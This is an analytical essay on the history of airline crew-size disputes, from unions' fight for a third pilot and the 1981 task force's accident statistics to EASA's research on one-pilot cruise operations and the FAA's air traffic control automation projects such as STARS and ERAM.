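Delta's pilots readily accepted the two-pilot DC-9. A committee of them evaluated the plane and recommended a crew of two, which their 1964 contract adopted. After the plane had been in service for a year, the committee's chairman polled the 75 pilots flying it, and only two wanted a third crew member. He was checking his own recommendation, but that bias is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

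ALPA as a whole moved the other way, adopting a policy in November 1966 that required three pilots on all future jets except stretched versions of twin-engine aircraft that the FAA had already approved. According to Komons's second article in FAA World (1981), the policy's immediate target was the Boeing 737, which the FAA certified for two pilots in December 1967. Through a series of labour arbitrations, ALPA got a third pilot onto the 737s of six airlines for a time.

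The arbitrators took the safety argument seriously. In United's case, they thought that two pilots should eventually be enough but that a third would make the aircraft safer while it was new. In 1971, another arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to use two because it flew in good weather and light traffic, but he endorsed three for other American operators.

In practice, the third pilot had few duties. He had to use the folding seat between the other two pilots, which an FAA inspector could claim without notice, so airlines could not give him any duty that the crew depended on. A pilot who had flown both the DC-9 and the 737 called the third pilot's job the "most nonproductive" on the aircraft. The DC-6 had raised the same problem twenty years earlier. The third pilot could still have been useful as a lookout, who needs no controls, but his lack of duties made the charge of featherbedding hard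 to answer.

The policy also split the union. Delta's pilots were content with two pilots in the DC-9, while United's insisted on three in the 737, a comparable aircraft. Concern about jobs better explains the difference than occupational identity, which both groups shared. United's union leaders expected layoffs among junior pilots as the 737 replaced the Boeing 727, which had a crew of three, on many routes. In 1974 ALPA tightened its rule to cover all new jets, but the wording let Delta keep two pilots on the latest stretched DC-9.

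Some of ALPA's own officers had mixed motives. Jack Bavis, an aide to the union's president, J. J. O'Donnell, told Hopkins that O'Donnell never really believed the DC-9 needed a third pilot but fought for one because union policy required it. Another officer, Tom Ashwood, said he took up the cause once he saw its "industrial implications". These recollections come from people with old political quarrels, but also from the side that had the most reason to insist that safety was the only issue.

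Airlines gradually returned to two pilots, either by offering pilots better terms or by fighting them. Piedmont offered higher pay and shorter hours, and Frontier negotiated a similar deal. At Wien Air Alaska, a company with fewer than 200 pilots, the decision to drop the third pilot led to a 21-month strike that began in May 1977. The strike was also over Wien's practice of firing its junior 737 pilots on each anniversary of their hiring and then rehiring them, which kept them on probation and at the bottom of the seniority list. The company replaced the strikers and flew a reduced schedule, and in 1979 a board appointed by President Carter got the pilots to accept a crew of two. Only United and Western still carried a third pilot on the 737.

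### The 1981 task force

The last dispute was over the DC-9-80, a longer and more automated DC-9 that the FAA certified for two pilots in August 1980. ALPA argued that three pilots were safer than two, without claiming that two were unsafe. It compared the third pilot to the backup systems that manufacturers installed in case the main ones failed. The extra pilot could cost an airline $200,000 a year for each jet, partly because keeping one aircraft busy took four crews.

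ALPA threatened a one-day national stoppage for March 1981. The new Reagan administration headed it off by promising an independent review, and O'Donnell pledged that the union would accept the result. The three reviewers were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater, who ran aircraft operations at a NASA research centre; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general and former test pilot. They had 120 days, in which they held ten days of public hearings, rode in cockpits on dozens of flights, visited manufacturers in the United States and Europe, and borrowed specialists from NASA and the Air Force to analyse the data.

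The task force found unanimously that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely, that the FAA had certified it properly, and that a third crew member would not be justified on safety grounds. It reached the same view of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, provided that these aircraft passed certification. Ashwood later called the exercise a set-up whose result was known in advance. He gave no evidence for this, and the task force published several findings that helped his side.

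Workload was still as hard to measure as it had been in 1947. Douglas had counted the observable tasks in the DC-9-80 cockpit and found fewer than in the previous model, but it conceded that this method missed mental work. Douglas and FAA pilots had also flown the aircraft on a simulated airline schedule, with staged failures and emergencies, and rated their own workload. ALPA objected that the pilots made numerous errors on flights they had rated as easy. It then counted the duties listed in operating manuals and found more work per person with a crew of two. McLucas and colleagues rejected this count because it ignored how fast tasks arrive and how complex they are. The union's original count of dials had the same fault. They judged Douglas's methods the best then available, but found no validated way to measure mental workload.

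### What the accident rates showed

Both sides had already used the safety record to argue their case. A Boeing study found two-person crews safer, but a Western Airlines employee reworked the figures and found three-person crews safer. An FAA study found a lower accident rate with two-person crews. When the task force applied the FAA's own criteria consistently, it excluded 50 accidents, and the rate for two-person crews became slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

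The task force therefore assembled its own data on accidents involving scheduled American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It classed 74 of the 230 accidents as crew-related, meaning that investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or contributing factor.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
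| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per million departures than three-person crews (1.46 against 1.73), but more per million hours flown (1.58 against 0.96). Both comparisons use the same accidents, and the ranking changes because three-person crews flew longer flights on average. Dividing the rate per departure by the rate per hour gives an average flight of about 0.9 hours for two-person crews and about 1.8 hours for three-person crews. Three-person crews had 18 per cent more crew-related accidents per departure but spent nearly twice as long in the air, so their rate per hour was 39 per cent lower.

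For most purposes, accident rates per departure are more useful than rates per flight hour. Crew-related accidents happened mainly during takeoff and landing, and every flight has one of each, whatever its length. An hour of cruise adds flight time but little of that risk, so counting by the hour makes aircraft on long routes look safer. Counting by departure still doesn't make the groups comparable, because the three-person group included wide-body jets on long routes, while the two-person group consisted of small jets on short ones.

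The published rates also imply small numbers of crew-related accidents, about 23 with two-person crews and 51 with three. Four more accidents over ten years would have erased the two-person crews' advantage per departure, and nine fewer would have erased their disadvantage per hour. McLucas and colleagues found only one statistically significant difference in accident rates, which was that three-person crews had a higher total rate per departure. Most of that difference came from turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on Boeing 747s, which had nothing to do with the number of people in the cockpit.

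The 737 allowed a fairer comparison, since some airlines flew it with two people and others with three. The task force also compared these crews and found no significant difference. The investigators' files did not help either, because the investigators had not considered crew size as a cause in any of them.

The task force concluded that the data did not demonstrate a safety advantage for either crew size, which was a sound reading of the table. But it also said that aircraft with two-person crews were "at least as safe", which does not follow from a failure to find a difference. With so few accidents, a modest benefit or harm from a third crew member could have gone undetected.

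### The evidence for a third crew member

Lesser mistakes are far more common than accidents, so they might reveal a difference between two- and three-person crews that accident statistics would miss. ALPA pointed to NASA's voluntary system for pilots to report hazards. The task force studied 282 reports of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude and agreed with the union that two-person crews probably reported such deviations at a significantly higher rate. Those crews also reported more trouble with distractions.

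The altitude result depended partly on guesswork, because the reports did not record crew size and analysts had to infer it from pilots' descriptions. For twin-engine aircraft, they could do this in 86 of 149 cases, and they divided the other 63 according to how often such aircraft flew with three people. Nobody had verified the reports, and two-person crews may have been more willing to send them. The task force added that the difference did not appear in accident rates or in violations of FAA rules. The comparison with accidents is the weaker objection, because accidents were too rare to show whether altitude errors caused any. The reports were the union's best evidence, but they were a better reason for closer study than for a rule.

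ALPA also argued that a third pair of eyes would help prevent collisions. Among near misses that three-person crews reported and noticed in time to take evasive action, the third crew member saw the other aircraft first in 37 per cent of cases. That is slightly more than the third expected if all three had been equally likely to spot it first, even though he had a poorer view. But the figure does not show how often the two pilots would have seen the aircraft a moment later and avoided it anyway.

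An earlier study by United and ALPA had found that the third pilot on the 737 spotted more traffic than either of the other two. The task force gave the study little weight because everyone in the cockpit had a stake in the result. Collisions were too rare to show whether a third pilot helped prevent them. Airline jets had been involved in twelve collisions in thirteen years, and in one of those, the DC-9 had a fully qualified captain in its spare seat.

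The manufacturers argued that a third person could also distract the pilots or grow bored. The task force found accident reports in which the third crew member had helped and others in which he seemed to have contributed to the accident. In a study of 17 approach and landing accidents, 12 of them with three-person crews, the third crew member had warned the pilot of a deviation only twice. But a study of accidents leaves out approaches in which a warning prevented one, so it understates his value.

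### Habit, money and the settlement

Individual pilots tended to trust the crew size they knew. In conversations with the task force, pilots used to three-person crews doubted that two people were as safe, while those used to two-person crews believed they were. This was an impression rather than a survey result, but it fits the division between United and Delta. It also makes pilots' experience weaker evidence in this dispute, since few had worked long enough under both systems to compare them.

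McLucas and colleagues thought it equally mistaken to say that advocates of a three-person crew cared only about jobs and that advocates of a two-person crew cared only about profit. They reasoned that pilots would lose their jobs if unnecessary costs ruined an airline, and that executives who removed a necessary crew member would cause crashes, lose customers and endanger their own families. These incentives are real, but a union can gain some jobs without bankrupting an airline, and an airline can save money for years before a small increase in risk shows up in its accident record.

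ALPA conceded that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary if the government and industry dealt with the conditions it complained of, such as crowded airspace and distractions in the cockpit. Its willingness to say what might satisfy it is one sign that its safety concern was sincere. But money clearly influenced when the pilots gave way. Congress had recently deregulated the airlines, and United was competing with companies that flew the 737 with two pilots. An official of United's pilots' union said that the extra pilot "put us in a very unfavorable competitive position". In August 1981, with ALPA's permission, United's pilots ratified a contract that allowed two pilots on the 737 and whatever number the FAA approved for the 767.

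ALPA thus lost its three-pilot rule and, with it, about four posts for every new jet an airline would otherwise have crewed with three. Pilots also began to lose the seat in which many of them had started their careers. But the campaign had raised problems that affected crews of any size, and the task force credited the union with a public service for doing so. Its recommendations took up several of them:

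- The FAA should give its highest priority to keeping aircraft apart, including electronic systems to warn pilots of a collision. The task force endorsed ALPA's suggestion that the first versions use radar beacon equipment already in service.
- Working airline pilots should join the teams that certify new aircraft, and manufacturers should make more use of simulators that reproduce whole airline flights. ALPA had asked for such simulations to be compulsory.
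- Airlines should keep passengers' problems and other interruptions away from the cockpit, and train cabin crews to manage without the pilots' help.
- Airlines should train every pilot to recognise when a colleague has become incapacitated, including cases where the signs are subtle. This risk is central to current proposals to leave one pilot at the controls during cruise.
- The government should consider giving pilots who report hazards stronger protection from punishment.

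The FAA allows an airliner to depart with certain equipment out of order, and pilots testified, as a complaint, that this sometimes included the automatic systems that had justified removing the third crew member. The task force thought the FAA had dealt with this adequately for the DC-9-80, but in response to the testimony it also recommended that future tests of crew size include combinations of such failures.

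## The dispute over flying airliners with one pilot

Two pilots became the standard airliner crew after the third cockpit position was eliminated. Aircraft manufacturers now want to let one of them leave the controls for hours at a time. Airbus and Dassault approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation rules, and they discussed two arrangements. Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), both pilots would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing, but during cruise one would fly alone while the other slept. In full single-pilot operation, only one pilot would be aboard.

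European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet in commercial service, and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, but they already let one pilot fly alone for short periods. Tired pilots may nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, then must wait 20 minutes before taking control again. On flights too long for two people, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can rest in turns. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), a rest period would last up to two and a half hours, with no relief pilot aboard.

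EASA set out to write rules for eMCO that ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety" to today's crews. This test puts the burden of proof on those who want the change. If the evidence is too thin to tell whether a lone pilot is more dangerous, the two-pilot rule stays. In 1981 thin evidence favoured the smaller crew, because the American task force had asked whether safety justified a third member.

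### The hazards of leaving one pilot alone

EASA commissioned a risk assessment from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), which worked with its German counterpart, DLR. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed European pilots and ran two simulator experiments. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) then compared a normal crew with a lone pilot in about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fire or a hijacking.

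Incapacitation was the most obvious hazard. A pilot may collapse, or may stay upright but gradually become incoherent. In a 1971 simulator study, fellow pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a subtle case, 90 seconds on average. Zon and Roelen wanted any replacement for the fellow pilot to detect incapacitation as well, but they found nothing that could. Eye trackers can detect drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere with them. Software that checks for illogical control inputs is slow to detect a problem in cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes but might miss subtle signs, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

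In *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) write that surveyed pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. That rate is very high, but the survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and the answers probably include a good deal of ordinary tiredness.

A pilot who has just woken is also a weak backup. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and in that time the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in while the other rests, but healthy pilots go only a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, which is less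 than the longest planned rest period.

Leaving one pilot in the cockpit also creates security risks. Depending on where the bunk is, a hijacker or violent passenger could keep the resting pilot from getting back to the cockpit. False satellite signals can shift the aircraft's indicated position without setting off an alarm, so detecting them depends on an alert pilot.

In many of the situations, nobody else would check the lone pilot's decisions. Zon and Roelen expected software to check some predictable tasks. The pilot would have to check the rest alone, and someone who has misread a situation is likely to misread it again.

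### What happened in the simulators

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) put nine crews through two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Each time, the captain had left the cockpit and the first officer was flying alone when the emergency began. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, improved and then had a heart attack. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed.

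The lone pilots coped easily with the medical emergency and less easily with the hydraulic one. Their median rating for mental demand on a ten-point scale was 3.0 in the medical scenario and 7.9 in the hydraulic one, which two pilots gave the maximum rating. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because another alarm sounded.

In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer began a diversion before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those the crew later changed the destination. One first officer had chosen Lisbon and realized only when he explained his decision to the captain that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. These cases show how a second pilot helps, but no crew flew the same emergencies with both pilots in the cockpit throughout, so the study can't show how many errors a normal crew would have avoided.

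Rank made the lone pilot's position harder. In the medical scenario, five of the nine first officers did not call the captain until the heart attack. Almost all the pilots mentioned the pressure not to wake a colleague without good reason, and first officers often said it was worse when the colleague was the captain. The captains found their part just as awkward. The procedure required them to wait 15 minutes after the call for any grogginess to pass before acting or joining in decisions, but in 11 of the 18 runs they started helping sooner. Because the captains had not slept, the experiment was a better test of compliance with the rule than of the need for it.

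In the other experiment the resting pilots did sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, used an A320 simulator early in the morning, after the pilots had slept for about three and a half hours. Four of the five lone pilots reported high fatigue, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. But they could not have the coffee or food they would have on a real flight, and the experiment again did not compare them with two pilots awake together.

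In three of the five crews, the researchers woke the resting pilot early and set off an engine fire about four minutes later. These crews took 1.0 minute on average to press the fire button, compared with 0.9 minutes for the two crews whose resting pilot had been awake for an hour. However, one of the woken pilots felt unfit to act, and his captain had to do both jobs. The result is mildly encouraging for eMCO, but it is weak evidence that grogginess would do no harm, because there were so few crews and the pilots woke from light sleep.

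### Flying with no second pilot aboard

Full single-pilot operation is harder to make safe because there is no second pilot resting on board who can be woken to help. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck considered several substitutes for the second pilot, and each had a serious drawback.

| Substitute | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| None, in today's airliners | Less safe than the standard for large aircraft |
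| Another person aboard, such as a trained flight attendant | Has to be on every flight and stay in practice |
| Automation | Has to detect incapacitation almost at once, then fly and land the aircraft |
| A pilot on the ground who watches several flights | Needs a secure, reliable link and may go from boredom to overload |
| A pilot on the ground for each flight | Complicates communication, with no apparent benefit over a normal crew |

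They concluded that the aircraft would in practice have to be able to fly itself. The pilot would mostly monitor it and occasionally make a difficult decision at short notice, which is close to the job Bainbridge warned about in 1983.

### EASA's decision and timetable

In June 2025 Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalent safety between eMCO and normal crews "can currently not be demonstrated". They could not assess the manufacturers' planned safeguards because the manufacturers had not disclosed how these would work. Their conclusion therefore applies only to present cockpits, as EASA also noted, and does not rule out that eMCO could become safe enough.

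EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews in January 2025, from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. It intends to write rules first for what it calls the "smart cockpit". According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), this would include new functions to reduce pilots' workload, and EASA sees it as a possible basis for new ways of operating later. For now, airlines would use the equipment with two pilots. EASA expects to publish a fully revised safety plan around the end of 2026, which could change the 2030 date again.

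### The case for eMCO

Supporters of eMCO can argue that pilots already sleep on duty, sometimes unintentionally. Many respondents to NLR's survey had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. Planned sleep in a bunk ought to be better than unplanned sleep at the controls, and it might leave both pilots fresher for the landing. Andrea Boiardi of EASA named better rest as the first aim of eMCO, according to Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023). Boiardi would have limited eMCO to the most advanced aircraft, such as the A350.

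Newer aircraft can also do more for a lone pilot than older ones. Several participants in Niedermeier and Buch's study found the hydraulic failure manageable because the A350's autopilot kept working and the aircraft guided them through the checklists. They said it would have been much harder in an older Airbus. Some aircraft already descend automatically when the cabin loses pressure, and some can land themselves if the pilot is incapacitated. Airbus has said it is designing further safeguards, including ways to manage drowsiness and let a lone pilot take toilet breaks safely.

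The main attraction for airlines would be smaller crews. Boiardi said that long flights needing three or four pilots might eventually use two. But Zon and Roelen expected no saving, because they assumed that the legal limits on duty hours would stay the same. In that case, airlines would pay for new equipment and training and get, at best, better-rested pilots. The commercial case therefore depends on longer duty hours, which would make eMCO more demanding than the version the researchers assessed.

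### The case against, and the campaign

The unions' safety argument starts from what the second pilot does. Jason Ambrosi, president of the US pilots' union ALPA, says that two pilots check each other's work and share the load in an emergency, and that one can take over if the other is incapacitated. NLR's findings support him on checking and incapacitation, and the hydraulic failures gave some support on sharing the load.

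Pilots in both simulator studies objected that a lone pilot could have a reason to put off calling for help. If airlines used the rest periods to schedule longer flights, interrupting the other pilot's rest could leave the crew without enough legal duty time to reach their destination. Some pilots also feared that first officers would learn less from captains if they spent less time in the cockpit together.

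ALPA and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) lead a global campaign called "Safety Starts with 2". Pilots' unions also lobby the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets international standards. The organization's position matters because eMCO is mainly for long flights, many of which would land outside EASA's territory. Two pilots' groups, IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association, also belonged to the consultation group for the European research, alongside Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and the airlines' trade association.

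On 6 December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign, bringing in cabin crew, ground staff, air traffic controllers and engineers. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Sara Nelson, who chairs its aviation section, says that "one pilot means no backup" and calls the proposals cost-cutting. Her slogan fits full single-pilot operation better than eMCO, in which a second pilot is on board but asleep. The alliance is a change from the 1950s and 1960s, when ALPA members took the seats of striking flight engineers.

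The ITF was acting on a resolution from its October 2024 congress, where unions representing nearly 16.5 million transport workers voted to oppose eMCO and any future cut in crew requirements. As the ITF describes it, the resolution does not specify what evidence would change the unions' position. ALPA was more flexible in 1981, when it accepted that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary. An unconditional refusal suggests that the unions are concerned about jobs or identity as well as safety, though they can fairly reply that the manufacturers have not yet disclosed a system to judge.

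### What the evidence decided and what pressure decided

ALPA credits its own pressure for EASA's change of course, but EASA could well have known what the experiments had found when it postponed its decision, even though the final report came out five months later. Both experiments had finished in 2024, and the researchers presented the results to manufacturers, pilots' associations and other regulators on 9 January 2025, according to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025). EASA, which had commissioned the work, published its new timetable twelve days after that presentation.

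The evidence is enough to explain why EASA did not approve eMCO. There was no proven way to detect subtle incapacitation or replace the cross-check, so the proposal failed the equivalence test regardless of what the unions did. But the research gave no reason to choose 2030 as the year for a decision. Political pressure could have had more influence on that date, although ALPA's claim is hard to confirm without a record of EASA's deliberations.

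Pressure had a clearer effect on how openly the researchers could discuss their work. Ferraiuolo reports that the subject was very sensitive and drew growing attention from professional associations and unions. In September 2023 EASA asked the project to stop updating and promoting its own website, and the researchers dropped their plan for a LinkedIn account. They had planned a public final event for at least 50 outsiders, but it became a restricted meeting with 28 participants.

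The controversy may also have limited the evidence. Fischer and colleagues wanted ten crews for the sleep experiment, each flying twice, but after ten months of advertising they had five, each flying once. They listed political sensitivity among the possible reasons, along with the location, the 3 a.m. start and the lack of pay. If opposition to eMCO did discourage volunteers, it contributed to a shortage of data, which under EASA's test favours keeping the existing rule.

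Pilots' preferences also affected one of the technical standards. Zon and Roelen ruled out heart, brain and body-temperature sensors for detecting incapacitation because they expected pilots to reject them as too invasive. This made the manufacturers' task harder, but pilots' preferences were only part of the problem, because the researchers also judged such sensors less accurate than a human colleague.

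### How far the third seat is a precedent

The dispute is politically similar to the earlier one over cutting airliner crews from three to two. In both, automation threatened pilots' jobs, and the union argued that removing a crew member would be unsafe. Manufacturers can point out that airlines went on to fly safely with two. But the third crew member's tasks had largely disappeared by 1981, whereas nobody has yet found a replacement for the second pilot's work of checking decisions and noticing when a colleague is unwell.

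Going from two pilots to one also removes much more redundancy than going from three to two. Suppose each pilot has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming incapacitated on a flight, independently of the others. A crew of two would then lose both pilots once in a trillion flights, and a crew of three would lose everyone far less often still, so both risks are negligible. A lone pilot would be incapacitated once in a million flights, which means tens of times a year in an industry that operates tens of millions of flights annually. The real gap is smaller than this calculation suggests, because the risks are not fully independent. Bad food or a loss of cabin pressure can affect the whole crew.

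American accident data from the 1980s supports the same conclusion. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite 51 cases in which a pilot on a scheduled airline flight became incapacitated, and in every one the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Charter and similar flying had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because accident records may leave out single-pilot flights that ended safely, and the small aircraft of the time had little of today's automation. It still shows how often airlines relied on the second pilot.

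Under eMCO the resting pilot would still be aboard, so the added risk depends on what happens in the minutes before he is awake and ready to take over. Manufacturers say their aircraft will be able to detect the emergency and fly safely until then. To meet EASA's standard, they will have to disclose those systems and let others test them with pilots who have really been asleep.

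## What happened when air traffic controllers were left out of automation, and when they were brought in

Air traffic controllers in the United States work for the FAA, which also chooses and buys their equipment. A controller who thinks a new display is dangerous therefore has to complain to his employer, usually through his union. Since the 1980s the FAA has involved controllers in some automation projects from the start and in others only after serious problems arose, and government auditors have described the results in detail.

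### The 1981 strike

In August 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers for striking illegally. To keep aircraft moving, the FAA borrowed about 830 controllers from the Air Force, Army and Navy. According to the October 1981 issue of the FAA's staff magazine, these military controllers made up nearly half the controllers at Washington National Airport. The tower's chief had feared he would get recruits, but the 30 who arrived were experienced. Within weeks the tower was handling 80 per cent of its usual airline flights.

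Permanent replacements took longer. The FAA's academy had only 60 air traffic students in July. It planned to expand to as many as 6,000 graduates a year, but a quarter of its students normally failed the course.

The shortage strengthened the case for any machine that would let each controller handle more traffic, although the magazine presented training as the remedy and did not mention automation. In 1983 the FAA introduced the Advanced Automation System (AAS), which it expected to make controllers more productive. It also planned to merge more than 230 control facilities into 23. Besides the strike, the reasons for the project included ageing computers and expected growth in traffic. Early design work went ahead without a controllers' union, because the strikers' union had not survived and controllers did not form another, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), until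 1987.

### The Advanced Automation System

The AAS was supposed to replace the computers and workstations in airport towers, in the terminal facilities that handle aircraft near airports, and in the en route centres that handle them at high altitude. Controllers had a lot of say in the design. A contributor quoted by Harbaugh (1996) in the online discussion *AAS, was it Ada* said that many "top gun" controllers were in the group that wrote the requirements.

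That recollection is second-hand, but it fits the criticism in *Human Factors Lessons Learned*, an article on the design of air traffic control systems. The developers of the AAS found that preferences often changed when they consulted a different group of controllers, because each controller's preferences came from the airspace he knew. People also do not always perform best with the design they like most. Controllers who volunteer for such work are likely to be more skilled than their colleagues, but a safe system has to suit a below-average controller on a bad day.

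The FAA wanted an electronic version of the flight strip, a slip of paper on which controllers keep track of a flight, but could not decide on its format or on the layout of controllers' screens. Li (1994) described this indecision in *Advanced Automation System*, testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Controllers may well have been right about particular strips and screens, but the FAA needed performance tests, and someone with the authority to act on them, to choose between competing preferences.

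SEBoK's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*, a systems-engineering case study, reports more than 500 changes to the requirements for the en route workstations in 1990 alone. Programmers had to rewrite 150,000 lines of code, at a cost of $242 million.

Controllers were only partly responsible for this. Li also blamed an overambitious plan and the FAA's weak supervision of the contractor, IBM. The FAA itself changed a basic requirement when it gave up most of the planned mergers, and it never settled how the system would keep running during software upgrades. The estimated cost rose from $4.3 billion in 1988 to $5.9 billion in 1993. In June 1994, as GAO later noted, the FAA scaled back the en route workstations and renamed them the Display System Replacement.

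### STARS and the late complaints

The FAA then overcorrected. For its terminal facilities, it bought the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS), which relied heavily on commercial products that controllers in other countries already used. The Transportation Department's inspector general told Congress in *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997) that a NATCA member had led the group that wrote the requirements and that controllers had helped choose the contractor, Raytheon. But after Raytheon won the contract in September 1996, the union could only advise, and the FAA did not ask controllers from a range of facilities to try the system until about a year later.

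The FAA had compressed an estimated 32 months of development and testing into 25. In its plan for human factors, the study of how people work with machines, the agency conceded that the schedule "does not provide time for any human factors design development".

Controllers eventually suggested 98 changes to STARS and technicians suggested 52, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAAs new computer system slow during tests*. STARS displayed information in opaque windows, like those on a personal computer, which could hide the aircraft behind them. On the old equipment, controllers adjusted the brightness by turning a knob while watching the screen. STARS required four keystrokes and a trackball, and controllers expected to spend much more time looking down at the keyboard.

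The objection to the windows was sound, because an aircraft that a controller cannot see is a collision risk. The worry about looking down was reasonable, although the FAA had not tested how much time controllers would lose. The complaint about the keyboard was weaker, because some of the difficulty would probably have faded with practice. Controllers were used to keys in alphabetical order, and the STARS keyboard was much like a personal computer's.

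The writing space met the contract's requirement but did not suit the controllers who had to use it. The contract called for a shelf with room for the keyboard, the trackball and two pads of paper. Raytheon's shelf had the room, but controllers could write on it only by pushing the keyboard and trackball into an awkward position. The requirement did not mention that controllers type and take notes during the same few minutes.

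Congress told the FAA to meet the controllers and technicians before it went further. The FAA then delayed STARS by nine months to work on their complaints, as Nextgov's *FAA delays STARS rollout* (1998) reported. The redesign slowed the system, which in tests took about twice as long as the old equipment to show aircraft positions. An FAA spokesman admitted that the agency should have brought controllers and technicians into the design as soon as it had a contract.

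The first STARS deployment slipped from 1998 to 2002, according to GAO's *National Airspace System*, and the FAA cut the number of facilities due to receive the system from 188 to 74. GAO also reports that the FAA spent $90.5 million on interim equipment. The controllers' objections explain only part of the delay. Raytheon had already missed a software deadline in September 1997 because it was slow to hire programmers, the programmers produced less than expected, and there was more code to write. The inspector general had an estimate for only one of the fixes, making the windows transparent, which was estimated to take two months and cost $1 million.

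### ERAM and the joint working groups

The FAA's next large project was En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), a $2.1 billion system for the 20 centres that control high-altitude traffic. According to the union, NATCA, the agency again began without involving it. When engineers had to shut down an early test in Salt Lake City, NATCA official Jim Ullmann called the FAA "stubbornly unwilling to collaborate", AVweb's *NATCA, FAA Spar Over NextGen Implementation Snags* reported. The FAA replied that such tests were its standard way of finding bugs and that it was drafting an agreement with the union.

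Ullmann recalled in a NATCA article (2017) that the FAA had asked the union to help in 2009. The union's leaders hesitated because they feared that ERAM would fail and that people would blame them for a system they had not helped design. Once they agreed, they told the controllers involved, "don't fail".

ERAM attached flight data to the wrong aircraft, displayed aircraft that did not exist and had trouble passing flights from one controller to another. Controllers in Salt Lake City and Seattle had to re-enter data by hand when they should have been watching traffic. The inspector general told a House panel about several of these faults in April 2010, according to Lowy (2010), and described them at length in *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (2012).

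In 2011 an independent assessment team at the FAA identified 17 hazards and found that ERAM was not ready for other sites, but the agency declared it ready anyway. Joint working groups of FAA staff and controllers called for a halt, and the FAA cancelled plans to start using ERAM at three more centres that April. The two sides then agreed on the system's essential functions and on a plan to deal with 117 problems before going further.

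Controllers were also right about the backup system. ERAM had two identical channels, one as a backup, but both had sometimes failed together. The FAA planned to remove a separate backup that used different hardware and software. Many controllers, technicians and testers wanted to keep it. The independent assessors also saw a need for a backup of that kind, and the FAA prepared to keep it.

In June 2011 the FAA added $330 million to ERAM's budget and delayed its completion by 44 months, to 2014. By August 2013 the FAA was using the system at 16 of the 20 centres, according to the inspector general's *FAA Has Made Progress Fielding ERAM* (2013).

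### Did participation cause the improvement?

ERAM's recovery doesn't prove that involving controllers worked, because too much else changed at the same time. The FAA replaced an unrealistic schedule and gave the project more money and more attention from senior managers. It spent nearly $16 million a month on fixes in the first half of 2011. The inspector general attributed the original problems mainly to management, including laboratory tests that could not reproduce real conditions and managers who ignored early warnings. Controllers could not have fixed the contract, under which the FAA paid Lockheed Martin more than $150 million in cost incentives despite the overruns. Serious failures also continued into 2012, well after the union joined.

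The 2011 halt is better evidence that involving controllers helped. That autumn, testers found a critical defect that had been in the software for at least a year and could have made ERAM fail at new sites. If the FAA had expanded in April as planned, three more centres could have been controlling live traffic with that defect. The controllers do not deserve all the credit, because the independent team had also warned against expanding, but the FAA had already overruled that team once.

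Involving controllers also seems to have helped the Display System Replacement. In 1996, the FAA signed two agreements with NATCA on the project. They required a scientific evaluation of the displays and led to a working group that settled disputes and included controllers from each region. The inspector general contrasted this arrangement with the one for STARS. But the project was also easier to finish because it was a cut-down version of one that had failed.

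The Center TRACON Automation System (CTAS), which NASA developed with controllers, suggests runways and landing sequences. Controllers tried many prototypes, and their experience led to many changes in the design. In a 1996 test at Dallas/Fort Worth, CTAS helped raise traffic from 102 to 120 operations an hour. A NATCA official compared it to "having a top controller whispering in your ear". It may have been popular partly because it gave advice and left the decisions to controllers, so it didn't threaten their jobs or standing.

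In 2012 GAO reviewed 30 major air traffic control programmes and found delays averaging four years in 15 of them. It listed too little involvement of controllers and other users as one of several causes. The individual cases also suggest that leaving controllers out made projects worse, but that bad management could delay a project whether or not controllers took part.

### Knowledge and bargaining in the same channel

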